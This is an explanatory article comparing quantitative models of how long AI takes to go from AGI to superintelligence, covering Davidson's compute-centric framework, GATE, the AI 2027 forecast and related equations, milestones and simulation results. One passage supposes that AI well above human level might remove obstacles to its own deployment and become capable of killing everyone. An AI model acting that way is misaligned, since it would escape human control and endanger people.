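# Time from AGI to superintelligence: a comparison of quantitative models

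## The models and the arithmetic they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. Forecasters call the transition from AGI to superintelligence takeoff. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so estimates of its length come from models, which are equations and simulations that link the research going into AI to how fast AI improves. Takeoff duration is the calendar time between a model's stated starting and finishing milestones.

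The idea behind these models dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". AI now does part of this design work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development work that AI carried out by itself, with only high-level human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Forecasts of what follows still span a wide range. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster gave a median of two years from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years.

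### The models

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, published in 2023 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts before AGI. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His Full Takeoff Model simulates software research, hardware research, spending on training and the wider economy together. Alongside the simulation, he gives only a brief estimate for the step from AGI to superintelligence.

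The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to study how automation would affect the economy. Its three modules turn investment into computing power, computing power into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output, part of which is reinvested. The model's scale of automation ends when AI can do every task, so it has no milestone for superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) published *Takeoff Forecast* alongside the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecasts how long it would take to get from AI that outdoes the best human coders to superintelligence if developers added no training compute. For each stage, they guessed how long human researchers would need without AI, then calculated how much AI help would shorten that time.

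Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced that forecast in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model covers both the arrival of automated coding and the rise in AI capability that follows, and it allows for growth in the supply of compute. Its central quantity is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

Another group of models covers only the software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress that comes from AI improving its own software, without more hardware. Eth and Davidson asked in 2025 whether such an explosion could happen. Davidson and Houlden estimated its size in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They give the size as years of ordinary AI progress compressed into one year, rather than giving a date for superintelligence.

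Economists developed the equations first. Charles Jones published the standard account of how research effort turns into new ideas in 1995, and in 2017 Aghion and colleagues worked out how growth changes when machines take over tasks, including research. These models describe output and knowledge, and none requires a threshold for superintelligence.

### Compute, software and effective compute

Training and running AI systems takes a large amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Physical compute is the number of these operations a developer's chips perform. By *GATE*'s figures, an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. Software progress means improvements in algorithms, data and methods that get more capability from the same hardware. Studies cited by Epoch AI found that the compute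 needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If new algorithms achieve with one operation what used to take ten, that operation counts as ten. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add. Because these quantities grow by multiplication, modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Four OOMs are a factor of 10,000, and one OOM is about 3.3 doublings.

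Software improvements feed back faster than hardware improvements, because a better algorithm runs immediately on every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. Several of the models therefore hold hardware fixed and study software alone.

Epoch AI concedes that using a single number for software reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses improvements that matter more at some scales of computation than at others. The models also define a doubling of software differently. In GATE, software has doubled when one operation does the work that took two before. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling when an improvement helps AI research as much as having twice as many copies of the AI working in parallel. By their measure, software has recently doubled every three months, while training efficiency has doubled every six, so ten doublings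 on their scale correspond to about five doublings of training efficiency.

### Distance and speed

Every duration in this literature rests on one identity:

duration = distance ÷ average speed

Davidson's simplest calculation divides a distance by a speed. He guessed that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training AI able to do 20% of them. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the gap would take eight years to cross, before allowing for AI speeding up the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland do the same calculation in different units. They measure distance in years of human work and speed by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Ten years of human work at a steady multiplier of five would take two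 calendar years.

When speed changes along the way, the average speed is the total distance divided by the total time. Suppose a developer covers the first two of four OOMs at half an OOM a year and the last two at two OOMs a year. The first two take four years and the last two take one, so the average speed is 0.8 OOMs a year, well below the 1.25 midpoint of the two speeds. Slow early stretches take up most of the total time, so the choice of starting milestone matters a good deal.

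### The research law

To say how speed changes, most of the models use some version of Jones's equation. Forethought writes it for software as

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is the research input, which combines researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. The constant a only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and represents what economists call stepping on toes, when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. At λ = 0.6, doubling the research input multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.5. The exponent β (beta) is positive and represents fishing out, the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, a R^λ S^(−β). At β = 0.25, each doubling of software cuts this growth rate by about 16% unless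 research input rises to compensate.

With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth slows indefinitely. There is good evidence for fishing out in general. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a constant rate of progress has required ever more research labour. Jones argued that growth stayed steady anyway because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept growing. *GATE* applies the same law to both hardware and software, with dollars of research investment in place of R.

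### When AI does the research

Once AI does the research, the workforce grows with better software instead of depending on the birth rate. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more productive ones, so research labour L rises in proportion to S. Davidson and Houlden combine labour with experiment compute C in the form R = L^α C^(1−α), leaving out constants. The exponent α (alpha) measures how much labour counts relative to experiments. This form assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute.

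If C stays constant, R rises as S^α. Putting that into the research law gives

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+λα−β)

and a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). Each doubling of software now has two effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), and the scarcity of ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λα exceeds β. The same condition in one number is

r = λα/β > 1

The parameter r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. One can therefore estimate r from the history of a field without knowing λ, α and β separately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the whole exponent on software. The dividing line is 1 in both usages, but with λα = 0.3 and β = 0.25 the returns to research are 1.2, while Ord's exponent is 1.05.

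Two criticisms apply to everything built on this law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to reducing research to a single measure of efficiency, because this implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from its output per unit of compute. Ord observes that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour and leaves out intelligence, which makes it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter. Extra copies may therefore be worth less than the law implies and extra intelligence worth more, and the equation doesn't determine which effect is larger.

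### Adding up the doublings

The law turns into calendar time most easily through doublings. Each time software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), so the time to the next doubling changes by the inverse. The doubling-time ratio for software is therefore

b = 2^(β−λα)

If the first doubling takes a time d, the next takes db, the one after that db², and so on. The total for N doublings is a geometric series:

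time for N doublings = d(1−b^N)/(1−b)

or simply Nd when b is exactly 1. The table gives the result for three values of b, in multiples of d.

| Doubling-time ratio for software | 10 doublings (about 3 OOMs) | 20 doublings (about 6 OOMs) | 30 doublings (about 9 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.9 | 6.5d | 8.8d | 9.6d |
| b = 1 | 10d | 20d | 30d |
| b = 1.1 | 16d | 57d | 164d |

The durations in the accelerating and slowing cases differ by a factor of about 2.4 over ten doublings and 17 over thirty. Whether progress accelerates is therefore fairly minor when few doublings are needed and close to decisive when many are. The first doubling time scales every entry equally, so an initial speed-up twice as large halves the duration for any number of doublings.

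Rewriting the exponent gives b = 2^(λα(1/r−1)), so b depends on λα as well as r. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λα. With λα at 0.3, b rises from 0.9 to 1.1 when r falls from about 2 to about 0.7.

AI Futures Project's account of its earlier forecast uses a different formula, b = 2^(1/r−1), because it tracks doublings of the progress multiplier instead of software. The two formulas are compatible. If the multiplier rises as S^(λα), one doubling of it takes 1/(λα) doublings of software, or a little over three when λα is 0.3. A ratio of 0.9 between software doublings then describes the same process as a ratio of 0.7 between doublings of the multiplier, so the two figures can be compared only after conversion.

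### Infinity in finite time, and what stops it

When b is below 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, d/(1−b). At b = 0.9 that time is 10d, so the values in the top row of the table approach 10 but never exceed it.

The continuous version leads to the same date. Set S to 1 at the start and let software grow at an initial rate g, so that dS/dt = g S^(1+λα−β). The solution satisfies

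S^(−(λα−β)) = 1 − (λα−β)gt

The right-hand side falls to zero, and S goes to infinity, at

t = 1/((λα−β)g)

At an initial growth rate of 2 a year, software doubles about every four months. Under the formula, it then reaches infinity in ten years if λα exceeds β by 0.05, and in a little over three years if λα exceeds β by 0.15.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the infinity to happen. He compares the curve to an exponential fitted to the early part of an S-shaped curve, which can describe many orders of magnitude well and still fail near the top. The modellers add a ceiling as an assumption. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as software nears the ceiling, reaching one half when software has covered half the distance in OOMs. Forethought's version lowers r by a fixed amount at every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, so an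 explosion that starts at r = 1.2 stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance.

The infinity also depends on the choice of a power of S. Ord shows that if the rate of improvement were proportional to S log S, software would outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date. He offers generation time, the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build, as a physical reason to expect something like this. If generation time has a fixed minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, so finite gains per generation cannot make software infinite by then. Training runs for the largest models can now last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten generation time by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how far either method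 can go.

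## How each model defines its starting and finishing points

No two of the models run between the same pair of milestones.

| Model | Starting point | Milestones in between | Finishing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Any larger share of tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks; a separate estimate covers AGI to superintelligence |
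| GATE | Training compute passes the threshold at which automation begins | Any larger share of tasks | AI can automate every economically useful task |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Superhuman coder (SC) | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder (AC) | SAR, SIAR, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | ASI |
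| Davidson and Houlden's software model | ASARA, a specified level of automated AI research | None | None; the result is years of progress compressed into one |
| Economists' growth models | World output growing at about its usual rate | Any faster rate | Output growing faster than a chosen rate, often 30% a year |

### Shares of cognitive tasks

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. Plumbing therefore includes cognitive tasks, such as diagnosing a leak by sight and sound, as well as physical labour, which the measure excludes.

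Davidson's Open Philanthropy report values the work in its 20% starting point at around $10 trillion a year, because world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% would be too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles could be enough for AI to reach it, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

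AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. An AI that could process insurance claims after six months of custom engineering qualifies even if no insurer has begun, but one that would need five years does not. This requirement also brings the starting and finishing points closer together, because splitting a job between a person and a machine is often awkward. An AI that can readily take over part of many jobs may therefore be nearly good enough to take over all of them.

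In Davidson's usage, AI can perform a task if one copy can do it, and can automate the task if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it now. His definition of AGI requires only that AI can perform tasks, while his finishing point requires that it can automate them. The distinction changes his results by less than a year, because his best guess is that the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time it had trained the first.

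An AI can count as AGI or superintelligence without anyone using it. Davidson separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact, and expects caution and slow adoption to delay the impact in most fields. But he thinks AI well above human level might remove the obstacles to its own deployment, making the impact sudden. Measuring from an impact milestone to a capability milestone can give a negative interval. For example, Davidson thinks AI might become capable of killing everyone before it actually adds $10 trillion a year to output, because adoption might lag far behind capability.

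Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. That period begins roughly where Davidson's main one ends, so estimates of the two don't conflict. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought the larger disagreement about takeoff was over the time from AI that has a huge impact while still below human level to human-level AI. He also separately estimated Bostrom's period, ending it with AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at about 100% of cognitive tasks, a phrase that doesn't specify how large the gap must be.

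GATE also uses shares of tasks, and it defines capability solely as the share that AI can automate. Epoch AI assumes that extra training compute doesn't raise this share until compute passes a threshold. Above the threshold, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at a default of 10^36.5 effective FLOP (Epoch AI's range is 10^33 to 10^41). After that, more compute only adds AI workers, so an AI that matches competent accountants, teachers and chemists would score the same as one that far outclasses the best of them.

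### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 forecast defines its milestones by the jobs inside an AI company. It reaches the superhuman coder milestone when the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Speed is measured by time per task, so the AI needn't think 30 times as fast. Coding includes implementing experiments but not choosing them.

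A superhuman AI researcher does the whole research job as well as the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher keeps those advantages and is also vastly better at research than the best human. ASI is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Coding is part of research, so a superhuman researcher can't come before a superhuman coder, but one system could reach both milestones at once if coding is the last skill AI acquires.

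The AI Futures Model starts from a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project defines this as an AI that, working without human coders and using 5% of an AI project's compute, would match the output of that project's human coders working without AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which revises the model, instead defines the milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. As a gauge of progress, the update includes an estimate by one of its forecasters, Daniel, that AI currently makes coding about 2 times faster and would make it about 20 times faster at the milestone.

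The December 2025 model keeps the April 2025 model's term "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) but drops the requirements for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. The AI now has to qualify as an Automated Coder and match the research taste of a project whose human researchers are all as skilled as its best one. A system could therefore meet the newer definition and fail the older one, so a duration measured from SAR starts earlier in the newer model.

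The TED-AI milestone for general ability is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is a thought experiment in which the AI arrives in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to fill them all at once, but it must be able to fill any 10% of them using half of the country's AI-relevant compute. The 2026 update's charts use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, a higher bar than Davidson's AGI, which only has to match a human professional. The model mainly estimates how far AI can automate and speed up AI research, and AI Futures Project describes its conversion of those estimates into general ability as very rough.

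A model needs separate milestones for coding and research to describe takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill, so its author presents it as a forecast of when an Automated Coder or a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The author leaves the period from there to ASI to models such as the AI Futures Model, in which superhuman taste keeps speeding up research.

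### ASARA and years of progress

Davidson and Houlden start from what they call ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". To make the term precise, Forethought stipulates that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Full automation alone wouldn't determine that number, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI, which would add little labour, or with a million much better ones.

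ASARA matches AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher in numbers and speed but is less skilled, because it copies all the company's researchers, not just the best. Davidson and Houlden think it is probably closer to the superhuman coder, which matches top humans at coding but lags behind them in research taste. Two forecasts that start from "full automation of AI research" can therefore start with research workforces that differ considerably in skill.

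Davidson and Houlden's model estimates how many years of AI progress, at the recent combined pace of compute and software, would happen in one year. It does not set a finishing milestone. They take effective compute for AI development to have grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase. The model does not specify what the resulting AI could do. Davidson and Houlden expect it to be significantly superhuman in many broad domains, but this is their own judgement rather than a result of the model.

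### Twice the gap between best and median

The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model define "vastly better" by comparison with the differences among people. A superintelligent AI researcher is as far above the best human researcher as twice the distance from the median researcher to the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure distance on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios:

log(SIAR) − log(best) = 2 × [log(best) − log(median)]

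Doubling a logarithm squares the ratio, so

SIAR ÷ best = (best ÷ median)²

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, of which skill at selecting experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. If the best human researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median one, a superintelligent AI researcher must be 3.25², or about 10.6, times as good as the best and about 34 times as good as the median.

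On an ordinary scale, the same phrase would describe a much weaker AI. If the median researcher scores 1 and the best scores 3.25, adding twice the gap of 2.25 to the best score gives 7.75, which is only 2.4 times the best. The published definition also mistakenly describes the AI as "2 doublings more above" the best researcher than the best is above the median. That would mean multiplying the ratio of best to median by four, whereas the forecast's own calculation squares it. With a ratio of 3.25, multiplying by four puts the AI at 13 times the best researcher instead of 10.6, and with a ratio of 6.25, at 25 times instead of 39.

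The definition is more demanding for tasks where the best humans are further ahead of the median. If the best translators work 1.5 times as fast as the median, an AI needs to be only 2.25 times as fast as the best, but if the best investors earn 20 times as much as the median, it needs to earn 400 times as much as the best. No AI could play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, who already plays perfectly, so a definition that required superiority at every cognitive task could never be met. AI Futures Project avoids this problem by requiring superiority only at virtually all tasks, which it specifies as 95% of remote jobs.

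The threshold for ASI also depends on which people the AI is compared with. The AI 2027 forecast compares researchers within one leading company for its two research milestones, but professionals across a whole field for ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. If the world's best researcher works at that company, switching the comparison to the whole field lowers only the median, so the ratio of best to median rises from 3.25 to about 10 or about 33. To qualify as ASI, the AI must then be about 95 or about 1,060 times as good as the best human, instead of 10.6 times.

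For the newer model, AI Futures Project restates the gap in standard deviations. It converts the fraction of people the AI would outperform into standard deviations above the median on a normal curve. A superintelligent researcher must be three times as far above the median as the best human. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI must reach about 9.3, a level that about one person in 10^20 would reach. Finding one such person would take more than ten billion Earths with today's population, so AI Futures Project imagines drawing people from parallel Earths.

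This version requires only a ranking of people, so it works for skills that have no natural unit. When skill follows a lognormal distribution, as the earlier forecast assumed, it gives the same answer as squaring the ratio. The AI's target still depends on the population. If the best researcher is one in a hundred, the target is 7.0 standard deviations instead of 9.3. For general abilities, the model fixes the comparison group by defining the "median professional" as the median person among everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, if all of them had trained for the job. Without this rule, the standard would vary with the size and selectiveness of each profession.

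### Three kinds of finishing point

The models use three different measures to define their finishing points. The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model use the gap in skill between AI and humans, measured relative to the differences in skill among humans.

Davidson's main model, GATE and the software model all measure effective compute. The first two describe their finishing point as the automation of all tasks, so they link the share of tasks AI can perform to a level of effective compute. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36 FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms. Davidson and Houlden's software model expresses effective compute as a multiple of its level when ASARA arrived, and has no fixed endpoint.

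Growth models measure the rate at which output rises. Growth above 30% a year, which doubles output in about 2.6 years, is a common threshold for explosive growth. Davidson considered defining takeoff as the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 30%. Statisticians could easily measure both growth rates, but an objection in Open Philanthropy's report is that AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held back output.

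### Three hard cases

An AI that far surpassed every human at AI research but was a mediocre lawyer and a poor teacher could qualify as a superintelligent AI researcher. It would not count as ASI in either model that uses that milestone. It would also fall short of full automation in GATE and on Davidson's main measure. Davidson separately tracks the tasks in hardware and software research, and the AI might have reached the finishing point on that measure. Davidson and Houlden's model would capture the full advance because it measures capability only by usefulness for AI research. In a growth model, the AI would not reach the finishing point until output sped up. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that the AI's abilities would stay so uneven for long. They guess that extending its skill to all other cognitive tasks would take a jump about half as large as the one from SAR to SIAR.

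If there were billions of AIs, each about as good as an ordinary professional at every cognitive task, takeoff would be over by Davidson's main measure and by GATE's, since the AIs could replace all human cognitive labour. The skill-gap definitions compare individual ability, so these AIs would not count as ASI however many there were, and they would also fall short of TED-AI. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the extra copies count as progress only if they come from better software. Software that let the same chips run a thousand times as many AIs would count as ten doublings, or two and a half years of software progress at the recent pace assumed in the model. Copies run on new chips would add nothing, because the model holds compute constant. Billions of such AIs might well make the economy grow explosively, but only if businesses employed them and had the equipment to go with them.

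The remaining case is an economy growing 30% a year with no AI beyond human level. A growth model with a 30% threshold would have reached its endpoint. Davidson's model and GATE would have reached theirs only if AI could do every cognitive task. If people still did a fifth of the tasks, neither would have reached its endpoint, even if companies were expanding very quickly with AI doing the rest. Under the definitions in the AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model, this economy would not have ASI. The software model has no endpoint and doesn't include the growth rate of output. Conversely, if a company trained a superintelligence and kept it inside a data centre, the skill-gap models would have reached their endpoints while world output grew as usual.

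### Why the milestones don't convert exactly

The models' starting points are hard to convert into one another. AI could replace every programmer at an AI company while doing much less than 20% of the world's cognitive work by value. It could also do 20% of that work, in offices and call centres, without being able to run a software project. Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and suggests that AI may have automated, for example, 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of all tasks. A different assumption would change how much AI helps with AI research at the same starting point.

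Converting effective compute into a skill gap requires a rule for how skill rises with compute. Developers can use extra effective compute to run more copies of an AI, make each copy think faster or make each copy more capable. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Developers who put more of the increase into capability would reach a given skill gap with less compute. The rule also has to cover skill levels above the best human's, where no one has yet observed this relationship.

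The units of effective compute also make the models hard to compare. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* points out that software efficiency is defined by the compute needed to reach an equal level of capability, so it is undefined until someone chooses a measure of capability. A new training method might cut the compute needed for a given coding score tenfold but the compute needed for a given biology score only threefold, so no single efficiency figure would be right for both. Base years differ too. Davidson counts effective FLOP relative to 2020 software, while Epoch AI sets software efficiency relative to 2025, so 10^36 in one model and 10^36.5 in the other are in different units.

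Estimating economic growth from AI capability requires assumptions about adoption, machinery and time. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGIs, with no additional capital, would raise world output about sixfold. The growth rate depends on how long that increase takes. Output would grow about 43% a year if it took five years, well past the 30% threshold, but only about 9% a year if it took twenty, so the economy would never reach the finishing point with the same AIs.

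## The compute-centric framework: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and beyond

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extends Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's report, which used trends in machine learning and comparisons with brains to estimate the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson added a lower compute requirement for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, then simulated how quickly developers would get from that level to AGI. Open Philanthropy's summary shows that his estimate of this time changed a good deal as he added detail.

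| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full simulation, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full simulation, with AI doing part of the work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

### The size of the gap

Davidson uses "effective FLOP gap" to mean how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20%. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. Nobody can measure the gap directly, so he combined several kinds of weak evidence.

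One kind of evidence comes from language models. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute to train than GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. That would take five OOMs, or about four with more efficient training methods. Paid work is more varied than language tasks, so the full gap could be wider.

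Evidence from human brains points to a smaller gap. Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume and intelligence that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold larger brain, which takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, would therefore add about 110 points. If a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much training compute, two OOMs would be enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. But AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do mentally. AI may therefore take over some tasks long before others, which would widen the gap.

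The gap could also exceed five OOMs if the hardest tasks require training on month-long attempts, while the easier ones need only ten-second attempts. But Davidson judged that AI trained with 10^27 effective FLOP still couldn't do 20% of cognitive tasks, which limits the gap to nine OOMs if AGI requires 10^36.

### Three ways to cross it

Davidson expected investment in software, hardware and the largest training runs to speed up once governments and companies "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he assumed would happen when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks.

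Spending on a training run can grow if the world buys more chips or if developers use a larger share of them for a single run. Davidson guessed that world spending on chips would double about every three years. He based this on semiconductor revenues, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production during the Second World War. The share of chips used in the largest run could triple every year, but only until it reached about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. He expected this to leave room for one or two orders of magnitude of growth by 2030.

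For hardware, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about five doublings in operations per dollar. He expected annual spending to grow 17% a year after the wake-up. Cumulative spending would take more than a decade to reach that growth rate because it includes the earlier years of slower growth, so operations per dollar would at first double only every three years.

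On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, each doubling of cumulative research yielded about 2.5 doublings of software efficiency. Davidson halved this figure for AGI because researchers get quick feedback on a benchmark but not on a system nobody has built. With research spending growing 25% a year, software efficiency would then double every 2.2 years.

Together, these sources raise effective compute by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and by 0.4 once the share of chips stops growing. If the growing share provides one of the four OOMs, the other three take about eight years at 0.4 a year. A gap of two OOMs would take two or three years, because the growing share would cover half of it. Davidson calls the investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

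The full simulation adds delays because factories may need upgrading before they can make a new chip, and extra production only gradually increases the world's stock of chips. It also accounts for duplicated research and physical limits on technology. With these additions, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone.

### How partial automation speeds up research

AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress. Suppose it automates a share x of the tasks in a field. People can then concentrate on the rest, so the human labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1−x). If output on the automated tasks rises by the same factor, so does total output.

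AI can also produce far more than people did on the tasks it has taken over, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. Davidson represents that limit with a standard formula from growth economics:

Y = [x A^ρ + (1−x) H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, A is output on each automated task and H is output on each human task, both measured relative to their level before automation. The parameter ρ (rho) says how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5. Because ρ is negative, the first term shrinks to nothing as A grows without limit. Since H is 1/(1−x), output can then rise by at most

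1/(1−x)^3

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The same formula applies to research. If AI can do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of all tasks, as Davidson suggests it might, research input is already 1.7 to 4.6 times what people alone would supply.

Automation shortens the best-guess duration from about 12 years to 5. A table of scenarios in the full report puts the reduction at 14 years to 5. Davidson points out that a much simpler calculation gives a similar speed-up. Suppose progress runs at a speed of 1 without AI's help and 1/x with it, where x is the share of tasks still to automate. Automating the final share f of tasks then takes time f without AI's help and f²/2 with it, so AI speeds up the process by a factor of 2/f. For the last 80% of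 tasks, that factor is 2.5.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The table gives median doubling times from Davidson's simulations at different points before AI can readily automate every cognitive task.

| Years before full automation | Operations per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
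| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

The projected growth in world output is probably too fast, as Davidson acknowledges, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to use.

### The range of results

Davidson's best-guess inputs give a takeoff of five years, but the inputs are very uncertain. With the AGI training requirement held at his best guess, takeoff lasts 0.4 years under the most aggressive settings for the other inputs and 27 years under the most conservative. To get a distribution, he ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range.

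He rejected draws implying that AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks. This removed combinations of a low AGI requirement and a wide gap, so the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff fell to about four years. Allowing for research to be easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff to about three years. He then used his judgment to adjust the results for things the model leaves out.

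| Percentile | Simulated, all cognitive tasks | Davidson's own estimate, all cognitive tasks | Simulated, research tasks | Davidson's own estimate, research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years | 4.3 years | 5 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years | 9.6 years | 12 years |
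| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years | 14.6 years | 25 years |

The research columns show the time from automating 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research to automating all of them. This period is longer because it starts earlier, before AI has sped up research much.

Davidson's adjustments widen the range at both ends. He lengthened most takeoffs by about 30% to allow for gathering data, deploying AI in research and moving people to new work. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts had found large jumps in 20 of the 38 technological trends it examined. Davidson cut that rate to about 12% because the group had gone looking for jumps, and then to 3% because general intelligence covers so many skills. He then doubled it to 6% because of an argument from human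 evolution.

The simulated percentiles also leave out every run in which full automation hadn't arrived by 2100, which is at least a tenth of all runs. Runs in which AGI is hard to build tend to have slow takeoffs, so including the excluded runs would probably raise the upper percentiles.

The AGI training requirement affects takeoff more than any other input. A lower requirement limits how wide the gap between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks can be. It also means that developers reach the gap while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it just by buying or renting more existing chips.

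### From AGI to superintelligence in under a year

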